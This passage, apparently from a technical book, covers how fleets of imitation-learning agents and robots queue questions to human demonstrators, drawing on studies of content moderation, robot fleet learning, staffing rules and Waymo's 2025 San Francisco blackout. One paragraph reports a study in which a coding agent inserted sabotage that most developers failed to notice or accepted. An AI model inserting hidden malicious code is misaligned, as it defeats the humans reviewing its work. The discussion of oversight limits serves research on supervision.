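The results above assume that delays don't depend on what the imitator does. In a fleet, each question lengthens the wait for the others, so the imitator's behaviour determines how late the answers are. Lykouris and Weng analyse this problem for the content-moderation system described earlier. They cite Facebook figures from 2023 of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

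In their model, at most one post arrives in each period, and each post belongs to one of K types, such as texts or videos. The program sees the type but not the post's true harm, which varies within a type. A post of type k stays relevant for ℓ_k periods. The program keeps or removes the post at once and also decides whether to queue it for a reviewer, who can see its true harm.

Two simple policies do badly. If the program never asks for reviews, every wrong decision stands for the post's whole lifetime. If it sends everything to review, the queue grows until most reviews come too late to help. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which one post arrives per period and a reviewer finishes a post every two periods on average. In that example, the excess loss of both policies grows in proportion to the post's lifetime. A fixed threshold for requesting reviews does no better in the worst case,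 because it ignores how busy the reviewers are.

Their algorithm, BACID, compares the risk of not reviewing a post with the congestion that a review would cause. Let r_k be the expected loss per period from the better of the two decisions, keeping or removing, when nobody reviews the post. Over its lifetime this adds up to r_k × ℓ_k. If Q_k is the number of posts of the same type already in the queue, the program sends the post to review when

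β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

The setting β determines how much congestion the program accepts. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(K × ℓ_max), where ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. With two types and lifetimes of 5,000 periods, β is 0.01. If the expected loss is 0.2 per period, the program sends a post to review as long as no more than ten posts of its type are waiting. If the expected loss is 0.02, the limit is one.

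The comparison standard is an idealized plan that knows the arrival rates and review capacity in advance, and whose reviews must fit within short windows of time. With the window length fixed, BACID's average regret per period is at most of the order of

√(K × ℓ_max)

for long lifetimes. If posts stay relevant four times as long, this bound doubles, while the excess loss of the two simple policies can quadruple. No policy of a broad class can improve on the square root. In a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, and policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

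BACID requires the average harmfulness of each type. If it has to learn this, it faces selective feedback, because it gets labels only for the posts it sends to reviewers. A common solution is optimism, which here means using the highest plausible value of r_k, so that the program sends reviewers more posts of types with few labels. Lykouris and Weng prove that optimism alone can fail. In their example, 50% of texts and 95% of videos are harmful, but texts stay relevant 96 times as long. The text queue is always longer, and reviewers always take from the longest queue. With high probability they never see a video, so the program never learns that videos are usually harmful and keeps all of them online.

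Their solution is to reserve one place for a post whose purpose is to teach the program. If the program cannot tell whether a type is harmful on average, and the reserved place is empty, the next post of that type goes there and reviewers take it first. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic version again got no reviews of the second type, while the version with a reserved place soon learned that it was harmful. The number of posts that ever use this place grows only with the logarithm of time. The average regret, up to logarithms and smaller terms, is

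√(K × ℓ_max) + K × ℓ_max / √T

where T is the number of periods. The second term is the cost of learning and shrinks towards zero. The first remains, because reviewers are still scarce when the program has nothing left to learn.

With thousands of types, K makes these bounds useless. Lykouris and Weng therefore describe each post by d features, so that a label for one type also informs the program about similar types, and they put types with similar review times into G shared queues. If review times within each group are equal, the bound becomes √(G × ℓ_max) + ℓ_max × d × √(G / T), again leaving out smaller terms. Reviewers work through each group in order of arrival, so the number of missing labels ahead of a post never exceeds the length limit of its queue. For a fixed delay of q posts, the total estimation error over M posts is at most

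√(2 × M × d × ln(1 + M/d)) + 2 × q × d × ln(1 + M/d)

The delay appears only in the second term. With ten features and a delay of 20 posts, this term is more than twice the first after 10,000 posts, but less than a third of it after a million. In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) study a related system in which a chatbot handles tasks first and a human agent follows when necessary.

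An imitator cannot adopt BACID's rule unchanged. When the queue is long, the rule deliberately lets more decisions stand without review. That may be acceptable for posts, because the model can estimate the expected loss from each one. An imitator has no such estimate, and the loss may be irreversible. The travel agency could instead apply the comparison earlier, when it decides whether to accept a new client. If the queue for that type of client is too long, the agency turns the client down, so no copy has to act without an answer.

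The reserved place is easier to transfer. A demonstrator who always starts with the largest group of questions could leave the only question about a rare kind of client waiting for days, and the fleet would learn nothing about such clients. Reserving some of her time for such questions prevents this. Because the reserved questions go first, the agency should limit them. Two an hour would take up about 7% of the time of a demonstrator who can give 30 answers an hour. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and that the average harm of each type never changes, so their bounds do not cover an expert who makes mistakes when tired or clients whose tastes change.

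### Choosing the batch size

The calculations support using small batches. With one minute of reading per client, going from one question to two saves 30 seconds per answer, from two to three saves another ten, and from four to five saves only three. An operator can start with groups of two to four and should not hold questions back while the demonstrator is free. The software should release each answer as soon as she gives it, so that the copies don't have to use old beliefs until the whole group is finished. It should then remove any remaining question in the group that no longer needs an answer.

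Engineers can detect duplicates by recalculating each question's query probability just before the demonstrator starts on it. If the probability has fallen to nearly zero since the copy asked, for example from 0.3, the question is redundant. If the software does not remove such questions and their share rises from 5% to 20% as the fleet grows, a demonstrator who gives 30 answers an hour will waste six of them. The operator should then improve the grouping or make the batches smaller before hiring anyone.

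Stale beliefs are harder to notice because the copies appear to work normally. Engineers can check for them by replaying a sample of recent actions with all the answers that had arrived by the time each copy acted. If a copy took an action on its own with probability 0.6, but the latest posterior would have allowed only 0.2, its beliefs were out of date. A growing number of such cases suggests that updates reach the copies too slowly. Clients' tastes may also have changed since the demonstrator's older answers, but the replay will show this only if newer answers reflect it.

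The most serious danger is that many copies make the same mistake. Suppose one model gives a 99% probability that the demonstrator picks A, another gives a 99% probability that she picks B, and both have equal weight. The first model is correct, but she clicks B by accident, and its weight falls to 0.01. With alpha at 0.1, the correct model drops out of the top set, and all the copies start choosing B with almost no further questions. With alpha at 0.001, it stays in the top set and the copies ask her roughly 98% of the time, so her next answer will probably correct the error.

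An operator can look for such errors by comparing the fleet's choices with the variety that the models predict. If each of 100 copies should pick A half the time, independent draws would very rarely produce 70 choices of A. The software should also record which answers each action relied on. If an answer turns out to be wrong, engineers can then delete it, recalculate the posterior without it and find the copies that have already acted on it.

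## Ordering the queue and adding demonstrators

Even after the software removes duplicates, a busy fleet usually has several questions waiting, and someone has to decide which the demonstrator answers first. The order affects how much work the fleet gets done, how long copies stay in dangerous places and how soon the shared posterior improves, but it does not loosen the rule for asking as long as every copy still waits for its answer. If no order makes the waits short enough, the operator can add demonstrators, but the copies then imitate several people instead of one.

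### Four orders of service

Suppose five delivery robots are waiting when the demonstrator becomes free. Robot 1 asked first, after reaching a kind of building site that no copy has seen before, and its question will take her ten minutes. Robots 2 to 5 then asked in order, and each of their questions will take one minute. Robot 4 has stopped in the road, and the others are on the pavement. Robot 1 had the highest query probability when it asked, and robot 4 had the lowest.

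| Order of service | Average minutes to an answer | Minutes robot 4 stays in the road | Minutes until the fleet learns about the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Shortest first | 4.8 | 3 | 14 |
| Most uncertain first | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Greatest risk first, then by arrival | 10.2 | 1 | 11 |
| Greatest risk first, then shortest | 4.8 | 1 | 14 |

First come, first served is the easiest order to run. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses it for robots that detect their own failures and call for a human operator. In the example, this order makes four robots wait while the human finishes one long answer.

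Answering the shortest questions first reduces the five robots' total lost work from 60 minutes to 24. But a long question can wait for as long as short ones keep arriving. In an earlier example, nine answers in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11. If those questions come from an open queue and keep the demonstrator busy 80% of the time, a question waits 13 minutes on average before she starts on it. If she always takes short questions first, the short ones wait about four minutes and the long ones about 20, and the overall average falls below six.

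Answering the most uncertain question first favours learning, but only roughly. A high query probability means that the models disagree about one choice, but it doesn't indicate how many other copies will face that choice. If 20 robots are due to pass the building site, a ten-minute answer may save 20 later questions, whereas answering an equally uncertain question about one customer's gate may save none. For learning, it would be better to rank questions by how many later questions each answer should save per minute of the demonstrator's time.

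Ordering the queue by greatest risk first favours safety, but it requires an estimate of harm, which the imitator's models do not provide. An operator can more easily rank copies by where they are waiting, since software can detect that a robot is standing in a road. Answering robot 4, the one in the road, first loses no output here because its question is short. If it had the ten-minute question, answering it first would raise the average time to an answer from 4.8 minutes to 12, but answering the shortest questions first would leave it in the road for 14 minutes.

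Smith's rule, from scheduling theory, ranks each job by the harm one minute's delay would do, divided by the minutes the job takes. A ten-minute question from the road goes ahead of a one-minute question from the pavement if a minute's delay in the road does more than ten times as much harm. Nobody can estimate that harm with confidence when it could be irreversible. It is safer to put questions that carry this risk in a class that always goes first, take the rest shortest first, and reserve a little time for rare situations, as Lykouris and Weng do for content moderation.

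### Why the rest of the queue matters

All these orders give each question a score, and the person answers the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a single task always gives the best order in their model, where agents can also search for the missing information themselves. In their example, each period of delay costs 4 for agent A and 1 for agent B. A has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and B has a 10% chance. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If agent C is also waiting, with a delay cost of 0.5 per period and a question only the person can settle, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. The order changes because A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to help C.

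An imitator cannot look up what the demonstrator would do, but her answer to one copy can settle another copy's question. A question that will probably disappear once she has answered a related one should therefore be able to wait, even if it has a high score.

Wang and colleagues calculate a penalty for the delay each pair of tasks would cause each other by sharing one person, then add up these penalties to choose the next task. If the person is available half the time and two blocked tasks have penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay, the task with the lower penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, for a penalty of 2. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible total penalty on average. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it cannot show how her accuracy would change if an efficient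 order kept her constantly busy.

### Deciding which robot gets help

Robotics researchers have tested similar rules on fleets that learn from people. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) studies one operator who can control only one robot at a time. The operator first manages four robots, and the software records which one they choose to take over. It then fits a scoring function to these choices, assuming that the operator is more likely to pick a robot with a higher score. When the operator manages 12 robots, the software gives them control of the highest-scoring one.

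The software learns from comparisons because an operator who ignores a robot may be busy with one in more trouble. In simulation, the robot with the highest learned score matched the one with the simulated operator's highest true score 79% of the time. A simpler method that treated every ignored robot as not needing help matched 32% of the time. In a study with 12 people and a navigation task from a video game, teams of one person and 12 robots scored significantly higher when the software chose which robot the person should help. The robots' own policy, retrained on the new demonstrations, improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

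*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) first formalized the problem of many robots learning from several human helpers. At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends free helpers to the unassisted robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. The main version puts stuck robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots likely to get stuck. For an initial period it ignores stuck robots, so that helpers spend their time teaching.

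Once a helper takes control of a robot, they must stay with it for a minimum time, which prevents them from switching back and forth. In the main simulations this was five time steps. Results were worse with one step, because helpers left too early, and with 20 or more, because they stayed longer than necessary. For a fleet of imitators, a minimum time makes sense if the demonstrator has to read a client's history first, but a copy in danger should be able to interrupt that time.

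Hoque and colleagues judge each rule by its return on human effort:

(helpers / robots) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten helpers on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their rule's return was up to 8.8 times higher than that of the alternatives. The ten helpers were trained programs, which never tire and need no time to switch between robots. In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push blocks to a target, and the rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. They suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy looks uncertain when it needs no help. The query rule of Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem in principle, since its models can all assign the same probability, one half, to the demonstrator choosing each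 push.

The measure rewards completed tasks per unit of time spent helping. Leaving aside the ratio of helpers to robots, a fleet that completes 1,000 tasks with 99 hours of help scores 10. If it ignored half its requests and completed 900 tasks with 49 hours of help, it would score 18, even if one of the ignored requests led to a serious accident. The measure also leaves out helpers' idle time on duty, and it counts robots' waiting time only if the waiting reduces the number of tasks completed.

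In the hand task, Hoque and colleagues' rule had the highest return, but its robots dropped the cube more often than those under some alternatives. When Hoque and colleagues tested the trained policies without further teaching, the policy trained with randomly assigned help also completed more tasks than the one trained with their rule, about 7,360 compared with 6,030.

A more basic difference from a fleet that blocks is that *Fleet-DAgger* lets an uncertain robot carry on with its own policy if it gets no helper, and only stuck robots wait. The priority list therefore determines which robots act without an answer. Copying this design for imitators would loosen the rule for asking whenever more copies were unsure than there were people to help.

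### Fleet learning since 2025

Recent projects have moved to larger fleets of real robots. Yu and colleagues found that running three robots in parallel yielded more than twice as many human corrections as running one for the same time. *SOP* (2026), which trains one shared policy on experience from a fleet, reports that the time needed to reach a given performance fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of robots.

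This trend may not continue. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two companies, trained policies on fleets of up to 96 robots. When the policies learned from human corrections, performance on two tasks stopped improving as the fleet grew, and performance on a third fell. The researchers give limited human capacity to monitor and intervene as one possible cause and changes in the data as another, but they did not test the two separately.

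Its alternative lets the robots learn from their own successes. People only reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded, and the software uses failures to decide which successful attempts to study more. With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Averaged over five tasks, the robots did 16.7 percentage points better than the human operators.

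This reduces the need for a demonstrator, but the robots are no longer simply imitating one. A success label records only that the phone ended up in its box, so a robot could get one by using a method that a demonstrator would never have used.

### Two people with one queue

Before adding demonstrators, an operator can estimate how busy one would be. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) multiplies the number of robots by the share of running time in which each needs help. From tests with single robots, it estimates that ten robots would keep one person busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long waits can last.

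At higher loads, a second person helps most if both take questions from a common queue. Take an open queue with two-minute answers, in which each person is busy 90% of the time. With one person, the average time from question to answer is

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 minutes

With two people, twice as many questions and one common queue, it is

2 / (1 − 0.9²) = 10.5 minutes

If each demonstrator had a separate queue, the average would still be 20 minutes, because one would sometimes be idle while questions waited for the other. With ten demonstrators, ten times the load and a shared queue, the average would fall to about 3.3 minutes.

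The gain is smaller when copies stop to wait. In the earlier example, where each copy works for an hour between questions, 30 copies share one demonstrator. About four copies are blocked at any time, and an answer takes 9.2 minutes. Two such groups with separate queues have about eight blocked copies in total. If they share both demonstrators, that falls to about six, and an answer takes 6.8 minutes. Giving the original 30 copies a second demonstrator would reduce the average number blocked to 1.2 and the time for an answer to about 2.5 minutes. It would also raise the ceiling on working copies from 30 to 60.

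These figures assume that either person can answer any question equally fast. Suppose each answer in the open queue at 90% utilisation takes six seconds longer because neither person knows all the clients. Utilisation then rises to 94.5%, the average time becomes 19.6 minutes, and almost all the benefit of the common queue disappears.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people with separate jobs supervise twelve robots. One takes remote control when a robot needs correction. The other walks among the robots, calls for corrections and resets the scenes. Zhai and colleagues say that this reduces task switching, and that it reduces training because only one person has to learn to demonstrate well and consistently, which can take months.

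A travel agency could do something similar by hiring an assistant who summarizes each client's history. If that cuts the expert's time per answer from three minutes to two, the maximum number of working copies in the earlier example rises from 20 to 30, and she still makes every choice. The copies' record must then include the summary, because her answer depends on it.

### How many spare people

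Larger teams need proportionally fewer spare people. Planners often use the square-root rule. They first calculate the load R, which is the number of questions per minute times the minutes per answer, or the average number of people busy at once. They then employ about

R + √R

people. For an open queue, this means that roughly one question in four has to wait before someone starts on it, for small and large teams alike. A planner who wants shorter waits can multiply √R by a larger number.

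| Load R | People under the square-root rule | Share of time each is busy | People needed to keep each below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 67% | 6 |
| 9 | 12 | 75% | 13 |
| 25 | 30 | 83% | 36 |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 143 |

The rule works because random peaks grow more slowly than the average load. When the load grows 25-fold, from 4 to 100, the number of spare people grows only fivefold, from two to ten.

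The last column uses the 70% limit on workload from the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Above a load of about five or six, this limit requires more people than the square-root rule. A large team can keep waits short while every member works too hard to answer well, and waiting times alone would not reveal this overwork. The square-root rule also assumes that questions arrive independently, so a team sized by it may be too small when many copies ask at once.

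### Imitating a panel

Suppose the agency's second expert is Ben, who joins Ana, the first. Each answers half the questions. The theorems of Cohen and colleagues can still apply, but the demonstrator in them is now the pair. For any single choice, the probability that the panel takes an action is

Ana's share × Ana's probability + Ben's share × Ben's probability

The copies learn the panel's average behavior, so an event stays unlikely only if it is unlikely for the panel as a whole. Suppose Ana and Ben each handle half the cases. If Ana makes a certain irreversible mistake once in 10,000 cases and Ben makes it once in 100, the panel makes it about once in 200. Ana's lower rate applies only to the cases she handles herself.

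The panel can also do things that neither member would do. Suppose that when a trip falls through, Ana always pays a cash refund and never sends a voucher, and Ben does the opposite. One copy asks whether to pay cash, and another asks whether to send the same client a voucher. If each question goes to a random expert who does not see the other answer, the client has a one-in-four chance of getting both and a one-in-four chance of getting nothing.

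Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, point out that a learner cannot tell from the recorded actions whether two consistent people disagree or one person chooses at random. Disagreement can therefore increase the number of questions. The copies may need only a few answers to learn what Ana always does, but they would need about 110, as in the earlier restaurant example, to establish that the pair splits 50 to 50 on a choice and not 60 to 40.

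Datta and colleagues built a learner for supervisors who perform a task differently. In one of their tests, demonstrators pass an obstacle above or below with equal probability. A standard learner that outputs a single action averages the two routes and gets stuck in front of the obstacle. Their learner scores every possible action, so both routes remain likely. To measure uncertainty, it compares the action probabilities of two separately trained models. Comparing only the models' chosen actions would raise false alarms, because they can choose different routes when both routes are fine.

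Datta and colleagues tested this in simulation on 100 robot arms that stack cubes, with ten programmed supervisors in four groups, each group gripping the cube from a different side. The arms completed an average of 26.7 tasks, compared with 7.0 under the earlier fleet method. In a physical test with four arms, two people guided blocks around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The return on human effort in this test was 0.71, compared with 0.13 for the earlier method. Datta and colleagues describe the two results as 2.8 and 4.5 times higher, but these figures measure only the increase, so the new values are about 3.8 and 5.5 times the old ones.

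This is good evidence that a learner can cope with several valid ways of doing a task, but weaker evidence about safety, because Datta and colleagues assume that every supervisor is at least nearly optimal. In the physical test, the arms also needed about as many resets after collisions as arms trained only on recorded demonstrations.

A common queue also causes a problem for imitators. If Ben answers only when Ana is busy, his share of the answers grows with the number of questions. The panel's behaviour then depends on how often the copies ask, which breaks the fairness condition. Assigning each question at random keeps the shares fixed, but it creates two separate queues and loses the benefit of pooling.

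The agency can avoid most of these problems by finding out where its experts disagree. It could give Ana and Ben the same 100 questions, without letting them see each other's answers. Where they nearly always agree, either can answer, so a common queue is safe. Where they differ, each client should stay with one expert, and the record should name that expert so that the copies imitate the right one for each client. The copies then have to learn both experts' habits, which can take up to twice as many answers.

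For irreversible actions, the agency could ask three experts and follow the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. This takes three times as much work, and it helps much less if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

### Tired and hurried answers

There is little direct evidence on how accuracy changes with the number of machines one person supervises. In Walden and Rouse's cockpit experiment, busier participants tended to make more mistakes, but these participants were not teaching a machine by answering its questions over a full working day.

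Software developers who run several coding agents are closer to the case of one demonstrator with many imitators. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them. Three agents at once was the most common number, and individual maximums in their usual setups ranged from three to eight. The developers missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which agent was doing what. Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a tool with a planning screen and an overview of all agents. With it, developers completed tasks 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak on average, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting the agents. Better displays may therefore increase the number of agents a person can follow without improving that person's corrections.

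Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The study did not compare different numbers of agents, but it shows that people can approve bad work even when they are supposed to check it.

For an imitator, hurried answers do more than let individual mistakes through, because the copies learn from them. Suppose the expert, when rested, checks a client's allergies 99% of the time before choosing a restaurant, but only 80% of the time when tired. If a quarter of her answers come when she is tired, and nothing in the record distinguishes them, the copies learn to check

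0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 80% = 94.25%

of the time. They skip the check almost six times as often as the rested expert. The agency may believe that the fleet imitates the careful person it hired, but the copies are imitating a mixture of that person and a tired one. They will also apply that mixture to the first client of the morning.

The theorems do not exclude this, because they guarantee that an event stays unlikely only if it is unlikely for the demonstrator who actually gives the answers. A larger fleet makes the problem worse because the demonstrator answers more questions while tired, and each copy then repeats what it learned from those answers. Swamy and colleagues raise a related concern when they suggest studying tasks in which users change how they control robots as the fleet grows. They trained their scoring function on choices made with four robots, so it might not describe what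 the same person would do with 12.

The agency does not want the copies to imitate a tired demonstrator, so it is better to prevent tired behaviour by limiting her hours, keeping her workload below the 70% mark and hiding the length of the queue from her. Recording the time of day and the number of answers she has already given would help the copies predict more accurately what she does late in the day, but it would not prevent the tired behaviour.

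The agency can also test for fatigue by having the software repeat a few of the previous day's questions each morning, some from the expert's first hour and some from her last, without showing her earlier answers. If she changes 2% of 200 early answers but 8% of 200 late ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The agency should then shorten her shifts and remove all late-hour answers from the posterior, including those that look correct, because removing only the answers it disliked would make the copies imitate the agency's idea of the expert.

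## Preparing for many copies asking at once

More demonstrators shorten the queue as long as questions arrive more or less independently. But copies of one imitator have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a single event can make them all ask at once. If 30 copies ask at the same moment and each answer takes two minutes, the last copy waits an hour for its answer, and the average time to an answer is 31 minutes. In the finite-source example, the same fleet normally gets answers in about nine minutes.

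### How one event stops a fleet

Suppose a storm closes an airport while 30 copies of the agency's imitator each have a client there. No copy has ever seen the expert deal with a closed airport. If the copies share a posterior, they have the same models and weights, so they calculate nearly the same query probability. Under the rule of Cohen and colleagues, each copy still makes its own random draw, so at a query probability of 0.3, about nine of the 30 ask at the first step. A query threshold involves no random draw, so all 30 copies pass it and ask together. If the situation is so unfamiliar that the query probability is close to 1, either rule stops nearly all the copies. Separate posteriors would not help much, since no copy has any answers about closed airports.

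A burst like this hardly changes the averages. The example fleet asks about 26 questions an hour, or some 4,400 in a month of eight-hour working days. The closed airport adds 30 questions, less than 1%. The problem would also be hard to notice in a pilot test with four copies, because the same event would produce four questions and the last answer would arrive after eight minutes.

After the last airport question, the backlog takes about two hours to return to its usual level, because copies that have their answers go back to work and ask about other things. It takes about as long after a night without the demonstrator.

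### Robotaxis on an ordinary day

No operator appears to have published records of such a burst in a fleet of imitators. The closest public evidence comes from robotaxis, whose software can request help from remote assistance agents, people in a remote centre who give advice that the software can accept or reject. The cars do not learn to imitate these agents, although Motional, a robotaxi company, says that plans its agents have reviewed can become training data. The comparison is therefore useful for queues and waiting, but not for what the copies learn.

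According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. In a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo reports that agents answer within seconds on average and that the car keeps making driving decisions while it waits. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Software improvements have also reduced the number of requests per mile, so requests grow more slowly than miles driven.

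The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. When an agent finishes a request, they return to a common pool and take another they are certified to handle. Waymo plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and miles. This should work well for recurring peaks, such as the evening rush, but such forecasts do not include unexpected events.

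### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that cars wait until an agent has dealt with such a request. This differs from the general case described in the letter, where cars settle most questions themselves. The short average wait for all requests is therefore a poor guide to how cars behave at dark signals.

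According to the filing, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

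Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

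A minority of long stops caused serious trouble. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge also made people wait when they called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews to report a blocked road. City officials said at a hearing in March 2026 that one response had taken almost an hour.

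At first sight, 70 agents should have been enough. If all 829 cars had asked once at the same moment and each answer had taken ten seconds, the last car would have waited about two minutes. But a car that gets through one dark junction soon reaches another. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 600 cars each drive for three minutes between requests and that answers take 30 seconds because the junctions are chaotic. By the formula for the ceiling on working copies, 70 agents can keep at most

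70 × 3 / 0.5 = 420 cars

moving. The other 180 are standing still at any moment, although each request takes only a little over a minute from question to answer. With ten-second answers, the same agents could easily have kept up.

Unlike in the finite-source model, waiting can also create new requests. A car that stops in a junction puts other cars in unusual situations, and some of them may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents helped them may have mattered. He suspects that companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can make delays compound. He presents this as speculation and also suggests that communications may have failed or that the cars may have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's account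 of a backlog fits an overloaded queue better than either of those explanations.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". A fleet of imitators can fail in a similar way even if each copy correctly follows its rule for asking.

### Better information or a looser rule

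After the power cut, Waymo wrote that it had introduced its confirmation rules out of caution during early deployment and was now "refining them to match our current scale". It has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests.

These changes may have removed the cars' doubt. Suppose a car sees no light at a junction and estimates a 90% chance that the signal has lost power and a 10% chance that glare is hiding a red light. If its rule is to ask whenever the chance of a hidden red light exceeds 5%, it asks. Once it receives word that the whole district has no power, that chance may fall to 1%, and the car can go ahead under the same rule. An imitator's query probability can fall in the same way, without any change to alpha, when new information makes its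 models agree.

But Waymo could also have reduced requests by raising the limit from 5% to 15%. The car would then cross when there is a 10% chance that the light is red. Nobody could tell this loosening apart from better information by looking only at the number of requests.

There is some evidence for each explanation, and Waymo may have done both. A blackout marker provides real information about the signal, and the thousands of successful crossings suggest that many confirmations were unnecessary. But the size of a fleet has no bearing on how unsure one car should be, so "to match our current scale" sounds more like a change made to save the agents' time. A blackout marker also doesn't show whether the driver approaching from the left will stop, which often matters more at a dark junction.

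Three figures would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Requests at dark signals outside marked regions.** If only the information changed, cars should still ask as often as before at a single broken signal. If the rule became looser, they would ask less often there too.
- **How often agents told a car to wait.** If they did so in one confirmation request out of 200, cars that no longer send 2,000 such requests will go ahead about ten times when an agent would have stopped them. If they never did so, the confirmations added little safety.
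- **Near misses per thousand crossings without a confirmation, before and after the change.** A rise would suggest that the cars now cross in situations where they should have waited.

None of these figures is public. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars used remote assistance and how often the human input changed the car's plan. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the data trade secrets. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had also declined to give the number of stalled cars and a timeline of the blackout at a hearing on 9 January 2026. Waymo published both three weeks later. Waymo also describes a falling number of requests per mile, but either better software or a looser rule for when cars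 ask for help would produce that.

The people who give confirmations can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked an agent whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The senator's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Nothing indicates that the agent was overloaded, so shorter queues alone would not prevent such errors.

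### The next shared cause

A marker for blackouts does not help with other events that affect many cars. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and they kept encountering situations they had no script for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Around the Fourth of July holiday, heavy traffic in San Francisco held up robotaxis until some ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). On 18 November, several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in the city and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

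These reports show that events keep stopping many cars in one city at once, for different reasons each time, although they do not show that remote assistance was overloaded on either occasion. An operator therefore needs enough capacity and a safe procedure for bursts of requests whose cause nobody has predicted.

### Staffing for batches

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculate how many remote operators a centre needs when requests arrive in batches. In their main case, a single car produces each batch. When the car approaches an uncertain situation, software simulates many ways the situation could develop and sends each one to an operator, so that the car has an answer ready for whatever happens. Daw and colleagues note that groups of vehicles or bursts of requests could also produce batches, and that the same mathematics applies.

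In the model, batches arrive at random times, each question in a batch needs one operator, and questions wait if all operators are busy. If a typical batch contains n questions, the centre has c × n operators. Daw and colleagues look for the smallest c at which the probability of all operators being busy is no higher than a target, such as one in 1,000.

They prove that for large batches, the number of open questions divided by n behaves like the level of water in a reservoir. Each batch raises the level at once, and the operators then drain it at a constant rate while they are all busy, and more and more slowly once some are idle. Because this process does not depend on n, a planner can calculate c once and multiply it by the batch size. If batches become twice as large, the centre needs twice as many operators.

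More frequent batches have a smaller effect, because the peaks from separate batches partly even out. Daw and colleagues calculate c for the busiest hour in large American metropolitan areas, assuming every car drives itself. They use Waymo's 2018 rate of one request every 11,154 miles, one minute per answer, and the one-in-1,000 target. The last two columns of the table multiply their ratios by two batch sizes.

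| Metropolitan area | Miles driven per year | Operators per unit of batch size (c) | Operators for batches of 100 | Operators for batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
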